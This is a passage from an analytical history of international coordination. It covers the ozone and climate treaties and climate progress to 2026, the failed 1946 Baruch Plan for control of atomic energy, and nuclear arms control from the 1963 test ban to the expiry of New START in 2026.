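The same reasoning fits Europe, which resisted limits on CFCs and then led on climate. Britain exported CFCs, and a ban on CFC sprays would have cost it more than it cost the United States. Kyoto's 1990 baseline suited Europe because Britain was replacing coal with North Sea gas and Germany was closing inefficient factories in the former East.

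The dollar figures are less reliable than the pattern. Most of the estimated ozone benefit comes from avoiding skin cancer deaths, some as late as 2165, and depends on giving those distant lives considerable weight. Kyoto's estimated benefits were tiny partly because its limits would have lowered future temperatures very little, so they don't indicate what stopping climate change would be worth. Sunstein uses the figures to show what officials believed at the time, without endorsing them, and thinks a better-designed agreement would be in the world's interest. In a published reply, Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, argued that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change.

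Magraw also thought that Sunstein had underrated a more basic difference, which is that a much wider range of activities causes climate change than causes ozone depletion. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, while carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, steelworks, cement kilns, boilers and burning forests. Every government has voters who depend on these sources.

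Coal and oil also had no substitute at a similar price in 1997, whereas Americans had easily given up aerosol sprays because a pump or a stick of deodorant did the same job. Sunstein adds that skin cancer is easy to picture and frightened people who liked to sunbathe, while climate change had no such image.

Free-riding then made things worse. If one country taxes carbon, its steelmakers may lose business to a country that does not, and total emissions hardly fall. Neither Kyoto nor Paris has anything like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with countries outside the treaty. The European Union has tried a milder measure on its own by charging for the carbon in certain imports, and developing countries have attacked it as an unfair trade barrier. A worldwide carbon price would not fully solve the problem either. Orszag and Dinan (2008), economists at the US Congressional Budget Office, agreed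 with Sunstein that it would make cuts cheaper, but doubted that it would change which countries benefit.

### How much policy has achieved

Projections of future warming have fallen, which suggests partial success. In 2015, Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses governments' policies, projected that the policies then in force would lead to about 3.6°C of warming by 2100. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives the latest estimate as 2.7°C. Almost all of the improvement came before 2021, and the projection has barely changed in the five years since. Some people compare today's figure with older forecasts of 4–5°C, but this exaggerates the progress because those forecasts assumed an enormous growth in coal use that few analysts now think was likely.

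Technology has changed more than the forecasts have. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024. Battery packs became more than 90% cheaper over a similar period, according to the research firm BloombergNEF. Growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets around two-thirds of the increase in emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Half of the avoided emissions are in China.

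Policy caused much of the fall in the cost of solar panels. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) broke down the decline since 1980 and found that public and private research contributed most, with larger factories mattering more after 2001. Private firms did much of that research and built those factories because governments had created a market. From 2000, Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity for twenty years, and Chinese manufacturers, with state support, expanded to meet the demand. But governments also had motives besides the climate. The United States began funding solar research seriously after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and China wanted an export industry.

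Estimates of how much climate policy as a whole has cut emissions vary widely. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser (2020) compared countries' emissions before and after they passed climate laws, and concluded that the laws had reduced world emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the United States emits in a year. Countries that pass such laws may have been about to cut emissions anyway, which would inflate the result. Annika Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) used a stricter method, searching the emissions records of 41 countries for sudden large drops that coincided with any of 1,500 policies. They found only 63 such drops, totalling between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes. This method misses policies that work gradually, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates.

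The treaties deserve less of the credit than national policy does. UNEP, the UN's environment agency, credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Paris did give governments a common goal and a timetable. But Germany had passed its solar law fifteen years earlier, and cheap gas did much to replace American coal without any treaty.

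There is no single figure for the cost of responding to climate change. The International Energy Agency put investment in clean energy at about $2.2 trillion in 2025, but most of that went toward electricity and transport that people would have paid for anyway.

### The position at the end of 2026

Global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. They grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of UNEP's October 2026 Emissions Gap Report. UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C inevitable. On the best path still open, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C, which requires cutting emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Countries' pledges would cut them by 11–15% if kept.

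UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The figure for pledges was 2.3–2.5°C a year earlier, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025).

Returning to 1.5°C after a peak would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of UNEP's summary. The Global Carbon Project calculates that all removal methods other than planting forests currently offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions each year. Late action still helps because the harm grows gradually, with every five years at the current rate adding about 0.1°C to the peak.

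Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, mostly because the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and oil use fell. The estimate ranges from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Carbon Brief reports that total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from fires and deforestation, are heading for a record 43.3 billion tonnes. Some of the forecast harm is already happening. Climate Action Tracker's list of recent climate impacts includes more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026, though some of those people would have died in a cooler climate too.

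The United States has meanwhile left the Paris Agreement twice, first in November 2020 and, after rejoining in 2021, again on 27 January 2026. A month later it gave notice that it was also leaving the Framework Convention, and the United Nations' formal notification, *United States of America* (2026), sets the exit for 27 February 2027. E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026) calls this exit unprecedented. According to KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*, American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered. Climate Action Tracker estimates that dropping the American targets adds only 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming, but the larger risk is that other governments follow.

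The United States sent no delegation to the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, for the second year running (Gelles and Friedman, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, 2026). The conference was the longest in the series, but countries failed to agree on its main text, the Antalya pact. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours because it did not clearly mention curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung, in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), blame the EU for demanding more than many developing countries could accept. Around 80 countries did sign a separate pledge to get 35% of the energy they use from electricity by 2035.

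Countries in the climate talks have never agreed on a voting rule like the Montreal Protocol's, so they need consensus on every important decision. In Antalya they discussed how they make decisions but could not reach consensus, so they put the issue on the agenda for the next conference.

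## The 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, offered to give them up if an international authority took control of the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere. The offer became known as the Baruch Plan after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, which left diplomats about three years to prevent a nuclear arms race. It refused the offer and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

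### Warnings before Hiroshima

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and he later assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, warning that a single bomb, carried by boat into a port, might destroy the whole port (quoted in Beard and Bronson, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, 2023). They also pointed to signs of German interest in uranium, and their letter helped to start the American bomb project.

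In the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt warning of an arms race with the Soviet Union, but Roosevelt died before they could meet. Szilard then took his case to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, but did not persuade him.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it before any country had one. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had impressed him, but he had mainly led Roosevelt to suspect that Bohr was a security risk. In September Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr's activities investigated.

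Seven scientists at the University of Chicago, including Szilard, made the most detailed forecast in June 1945, in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, and that cornering the world's uranium would not work because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. Without an agreement, they wrote, the race would begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of a bomb, and other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. They wanted the United States to show the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island, because other countries would find it hard to trust an American proposal to ban the weapon if the United States had first destroyed a Japanese city with it without warning.

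The Franck Report was almost exactly right about the timing of the first Soviet test, which came four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. But it underestimated how powerful the weapons would be. It predicted a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT within ten years, and the first atomic test reached that size five weeks after the report. In 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen device about 500 times as powerful.

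Bohr and the Chicago scientists gave their warnings in secret, so the public first heard such warnings in the months after August 1945. By then atomic bombs had killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The bombings also served as a warning, because they made it easy to imagine a war in which both sides had atomic bombs.

Governments reacted quickly. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution.

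### Why inspection would not be enough

Most people who wanted to control the bomb thought first of a ban, with inspectors to enforce it. The State Department put the problem to five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They too began with inspection, and gave it up within weeks. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, explained why. (Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the supervising committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.)

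International control is difficult mainly because peaceful and military atomic work share most of the same steps. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators meant to do with it. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as gauges and accounts. Few good scientists would want the job, and those who took it would soon know less than the engineers they were watching. A country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat.

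The consultants based their solution on the fact that a chain reaction needs uranium, so anyone who wants a bomb has to start by mining it. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Countries and companies could keep the activities the consultants considered safe, such as medical tracers, small research reactors and some power stations.

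Under this arrangement, only the Authority could legally mine uranium, so any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for, and nobody would have to guess at intentions.

The plan would have given warning of an attempt to build a bomb, but would not have made building one impossible. The Authority was to spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize those on theirs. Baruch later estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of such a seizure, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The safety margin was also smaller than the consultants believed, because they counted on "denaturing" reactor fuel (mixing in other isotopes to spoil it for weapons), which does not work reliably for plutonium.

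Under the Baruch Plan, the Atomic Development Authority would take charge of raw materials first. The plan left most of the remaining timetable to the negotiators, including the date on which the United States would stop making bombs.

### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress would accept him. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies than the report had, but his main addition was punishment for violations. According to the US Department of Energy's history, OSTI's *International control*, the consultants had deliberately not mentioned enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

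In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The veto normally allowed each of the five great powers to block the Council's decisions. It was the Soviet Union's main protection because the United States and its allies had a majority on the Council.

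Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, thought Baruch was wrong to insist that no country be able to veto its punishment for breaking the treaty. They pointed out that if a great power broke it, the others could go to war with that power whether or not it cast a veto. Baruch's rule therefore had little practical value, but once he had told the American public that it was essential, he could hardly drop it.

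Baruch also set the order of steps, which the consultants had left open. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Meanwhile, the Authority would survey every country's uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had, then abandon the plan and keep its own bombs. Wallace complained at the time that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and that Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

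### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any at the time. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In July, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, Gromyko asked why countries should stockpile atomic weapons if they all agreed that atomic energy was for peaceful use. The United States tested two atomic bombs that month at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

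Stalin's papers show that the Soviet position shifted slightly in the six months after Baruch's speech, although *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, describes a debate in which neither side moved at all. The historian David Holloway examined the papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out international control. Stalin then approved a call for permanent inspection bodies, though he wanted them under the Security Council, where he had a veto. Holloway cautions that neither man necessarily thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

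On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report that included Baruch's proposals. Ten countries voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote was not final, because the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Soviet physicists had started up their first reactor, in Moscow, on 25 December, five days before the vote.

The talks continued without progress until November 1949, as Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress. Some people in the United States and Britain wanted to impose control by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. On 29 August that year the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly.

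### The bargaining problem

The table shows why two governments that both feared an arms race might still have one. In it, each government can either comply with an agreement or arm. For the United States, arming means keeping its bombs, and for the Soviet Union it means building them in secret. The numbers are illustrative, with higher being better and the American result listed first.

| | Soviet Union complies | Soviet Union arms |
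|---|---|---|
| **United States complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States arms** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each government does best, with a payoff of 3, if both comply. But a government that complies alone gets 0, because it has no bomb and its rival does. Arming is worth 2 if the other side complies and 1 if it also arms. If the chance that the other side complies is p, complying is worth 3p on average and arming is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Complying is therefore better only if p is more than one half.

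Complying requires much more trust if being the only side without a bomb is a disaster. If that outcome is worth −10 instead of 0, complying is worth 3p − 10(1 − p), or 13p − 10, which beats arming only if p is above 11/12, or about 92%. Neither government was likely to be that sure the other would comply. The Soviet Union had recently lost some 27 million people in a war that began when Germany broke a non-aggression pact, and Americans remembered Pearl Harbor.

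Inspection would normally help, because each side could catch the other cheating before it got a bomb. But in 1946 American planners did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were, so inspections thorough enough to reassure them would also have given them a list of targets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict between transparency and security is a general reason arms control is rare.

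The two sides also could not easily limit their risk by taking small steps in turn, as rivals normally can, because the early steps were hard to reverse. Once the Soviet Union had revealed where its uranium was, it could not make that information secret again, and the United States could not quickly replace bombs it had dismantled.

All this assumes that both governments preferred a world without atomic weapons to one in which they alone had them. Franck and colleagues believed this, writing that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire for agreement, could prevent one. If a government instead values being the only one armed at 4 rather than 2, arming is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is always more than the 3p it gets from not arming. Such a government will arm however much it trusts the other side, unless it expects to be caught and stopped.

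### Why the talks failed

Some accounts attribute the plan's failure to Stalin. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he was close to having his own bomb and would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. This overstates how close he was, since the first Soviet test was more than two and a half years away when the commission voted. But he had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and there is no sign that he considered stopping it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. He added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either, so the remark doesn't settle what Stalin would have done if the Americans had offered to disarm early, which they never did.

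Other historians doubt that the American offer was serious. Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch designed it as an obvious propaganda ploy. Wu more mildly criticizes American negotiators for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

American officials were in no hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, which he would not discuss, so few people could check his estimate. The Chicago scientists had said that buying up uranium would fail. By the middle of 1946 Truman had lost interest in international control, and Baruch's team preferred no deal to a concession. But the consultants whose scheme Baruch adapted seem to have believed in it, so propaganda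 can explain the terms he added better than it explains the plan as a whole.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think even clear and well-informed policymaking would probably not have led to an agreement. In February 1946 the news broke that Soviet spies had penetrated the atomic project, and the American and Soviet governments were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Only a very different history might have helped. The historian Vladislav Zubok has raised one possibility, that Stalin could have died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors. Barton Bernstein had reached a similar conclusion in 1974, arguing that neither country was prepared to take the risks the other required.

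Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed* (1975), put more weight on 1944, when Roosevelt rejected Bohr's proposal to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project. Telling Stalin then would at least have come before the quarrels of 1946. But he already knew about the project from his spies and had started a small one of his own, so the news would not have surprised him and might not have won his trust.

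Distrust is probably the best single explanation for the plan's failure, because it also accounts for much of what Stalin and Baruch did. Rewording the plan would not have removed that distrust. Calling the failure "overdetermined" is still a strong conclusion to draw from a single case. The claim that no offer could have worked depends mostly on what Stalin would have accepted, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

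### Fast foresight without agreement

The United States presented its plan ten months after Hiroshima. If both sides had carried it out, it would have removed most of the danger of a surprise atomic attack and so counted as adequate action. Despite early recognition of the danger, the first treaty to restrict nuclear testing came only in 1963, about 18 years after the public warning, compared with 13 years for the Montreal Protocol.

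Foresight may even have made the arms race start earlier. Szilard and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt because they foresaw a dangerous weapon, which led to an American bomb. The Franck Report says that fear of a German bomb was the main reason for building one so quickly. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He guessed that the two countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to urge Stalin to build one too.

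In 1946 the American and Soviet governments each believed that they would be at the other's mercy if they alone gave up the bomb. The United States, by contrast, stood to gain from giving up CFCs even if no other country did, and learning that CFCs destroy ozone gave nobody a reason to make more of them.

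## Nuclear arms control from 1963 to the end of New START

After the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, it was too late to prevent a nuclear arms race, so governments tried to limit it. Between 1963 and 2010 they reached eight main agreements, covering nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, and the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals. The world now has less than a fifth of the warheads it had in 1986, and far fewer countries have built them than American leaders expected. But only two of the eight agreements are still in force, and since February 2026 no treaty has limited the American or Russian arsenal.

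| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Air samples and sensors outside the other's territory | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons outside five countries | International inspectors at civilian nuclear sites | In force |
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
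| ABM Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | US withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites and on-site inspections | US withdrew in 2019 |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Satellites, inspections and data exchanges | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (1996) | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide network of sensors | Never in force |
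| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers each | Satellites, inspections and data exchanges | Expired in 2026 |

### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its planners expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout sickened people on Rongelap, an atoll 110 miles away, and 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the US Navy's danger zone. The test became known worldwide when the fishermen returned home ill.

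The Castle Bravo nuclear test showed that preparing for nuclear war could poison people in peacetime, a danger few people had considered. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within weeks, arguing that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could catch up by cheating during a halt.

Both countries stopped testing in late 1958 and negotiated over a permanent ban, continuing even after the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe how the talks stuck on underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. New data from American scientists suggested that telling them apart was even harder than experts had thought. This strengthened the case for sending inspectors, though the data turned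 out to be misleading. The United States wanted 20 inspections a year and eventually considered as few as five, while the Soviet Union never offered more than three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The Baruch Plan had run into the same conflict between openness and security.

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two superpowers were close to war for thirteen days. The crisis made both leaders more eager for a test ban treaty but did not settle their argument about inspectors. They avoided that argument by leaving underground tests out of the ban. After that change, negotiators in Moscow needed only 12 days to agree on the treaty, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The American, Soviet and British governments signed it on 5 August 1963.

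The treaty largely solved the fallout problem, although France and China kept testing in the atmosphere, with China continuing until 1980. It came too late to prevent the fallout from the tests of the 1950s. Burr and Montford cite a US government study which tentatively concluded that this fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, because the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and continued to develop new weapons.

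### Kennedy's forecast

President John F. Kennedy wanted a test ban largely to keep other countries from getting the bomb. At a news conference on 21 March 1963, he said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He had been gloomier in a 1960 election debate, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, where he spoke of 10, 15 or 20 countries with a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964.

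The actual number of nuclear-armed states was five in 1964, six in 1970 and seven in 1975. The 1975 figure includes Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons, and India, which called its 1974 test peaceful. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return, they could have nuclear power, and the five recognised nuclear states promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors visited only the sites that a government declared, which let Iraq run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites until the 1991 Gulf War. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal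 in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

Kennedy's forecast may have failed because people acted on it. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to account for the fact that countries with no interest in a bomb were the most likely to join the treaty, and concluded that it had still done a lot to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But the United States also protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, so they had less need for their own weapons, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. The forecast was probably too high in any case, because several countries that could have built a bomb, such as Canada, showed little desire for one.

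### Counting missiles from space

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so extra missiles added little to their security. Missile defences threatened to change that, because if one side could shoot down missiles, the other would build more to get through. A defence would also work best against the few missiles that survived a first strike, which could make striking first more tempting.

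In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM (Anti-Ballistic Missile) Treaty, which allowed each side 200 interceptors, later reduced to 100. On the same day they signed SALT I, a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. These were the first limits on their arsenals, and they came 27 years after scientists began to warn the public about an arms race.

Satellites made the agreements possible because each government could use them to count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors across a border. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them, according to the State Department text in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. But satellite images can't show how many warheads a missile carries, and SALT I did not limit warheads or bombers. The Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First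 Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded* explains that both countries were therefore free to keep enlarging their forces, especially by putting several warheads on each missile.

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count, puts the world total at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, roughly twice the number in 1963, after 23 years of nuclear treaties.

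### Inspectors on the ground

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed new missiles that could reach all of Western Europe, and in 1983 NATO began deploying American missiles that could reach Soviet targets within minutes. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted to end this contest and accepted inspections that his predecessors had refused. In December 1987 he and President Ronald Reagan signed the INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspectors watched the destruction, and others kept watch outside a missile factory in each country.

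START I (the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty), signed in July 1991, was the first treaty to make the United States and the Soviet Union cut their long-range forces. It also required them to destroy surplus missiles, submarine launch tubes and bombers.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers underground tests, which Kennedy and Khrushchev had left out of the 1963 ban. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested a bomb since 1996.

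In 2026, American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that sensors of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty recorded two tiny seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far too weak for the network to identify their cause. Inspectors could visit the site to find out, but the treaty allows such visits only once it is in force.

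New START replaced START I, whose inspections had ended in December 2009. It limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, including spares, so that neither could keep a large reserve for a quick build-up. Liang and Kimball write in *New START on the Brink* (2026) that it was the first treaty to let inspectors directly count the warheads on a missile. Each country could inspect the other's forces up to 18 times a year. Negotiators even agreed on the "two rolls of adhesive tape" an inspector could bring, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026).

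### Did the treaties cause the restraint?

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments mostly comply with treaties because few treaties require much more than governments would have done anyway. Several nuclear agreements fit this description. The United States had stopped adding missile silos five years before SALT I froze their number. The Joint Chiefs accepted the 1963 test ban on conditions that included continued underground testing. When Republican senators resisted New START, the Obama administration offered a plan to spend $85 billion on the nuclear weapons complex over five years.

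Treaties also contributed less to the largest reductions than officials often suggest. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the fall since 1986 happened in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union broke up. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without any treaty or inspections. START I did not require either country to dismantle any warheads.

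Some agreements changed what governments built. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences while the United States and the Soviet Union were still developing them, and under the INF Treaty both countries destroyed missiles they had only just deployed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States and Russia later planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits.

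Inspections also gave each government some of the trust in the other that it had lacked in 1946. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that without inspections, intelligence estimates become less precise and commanders ask for more weapons in case the high estimate is right. The treaties seem to have done more to maintain restraint than to start it, since the deepest cuts came when relations improved for other reasons.

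### The near misses of 1962 and 1983

None of these agreements would have prevented the incidents that came closest to nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board the submarine, recalled that the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo prepared. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on B-59, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners have questioned parts of Orlov's story.

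On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite signaled the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few. He reported the warning as a false alarm, though he could not yet be sure. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered it.

Six weeks later, NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces put some nuclear-armed aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared an attack. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in West Germany, noticed the unusual activity and decided not to raise the alert level on his own side.

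In each incident, somebody made a good decision with poor information, and another person might have decided differently. A different decision would not necessarily have led to full nuclear war. A torpedo fired at a destroyer might not have escalated that far, and Petrov's superiors could have dismissed the warning themselves. But the outcome depended on luck more than any government had planned for.

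The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If the chance of war is r every year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years is (1 − r)⁷⁷, which is 93% if r is 0.1%, 46% if r is 1%, and 2% if r is 5%. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with a yearly risk of 5% but quite consistent with a risk of 1%, which would make a nuclear war more likely than not within an 80-year lifetime.

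Treaties that cut the number of warheads do more to reduce the damage from a war than to reduce the chance of a mistake. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that countries still keep between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert.

### How the limits lapsed

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 because it wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. It then built 44 interceptors, fewer than the treaty's limit of 100, but placed them to cover the whole country, which the treaty had banned. In 2018 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, presented several new weapons that could evade such defences and described them as a response to the American withdrawal. SIPRI cites an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome,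 the much larger missile defence that the United States now plans.

The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the Trump administration withdrew. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. Russia has since attacked Ukraine with the Oreshnik, a missile whose range the treaty prohibited. SIPRI reports that it carried conventional warheads but can also carry nuclear ones.

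Inspections under New START stopped years before the treaty's limits expired. The United States and Russia suspended them in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped exchanging data, though it promised to stay within the limits. Putin demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks. American officials later judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times in 2024, but had not exceeded the limits on a large scale.

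New START allowed only one extension, of five years, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but apparently never replied formally. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, he called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension, and no negotiations were under way.

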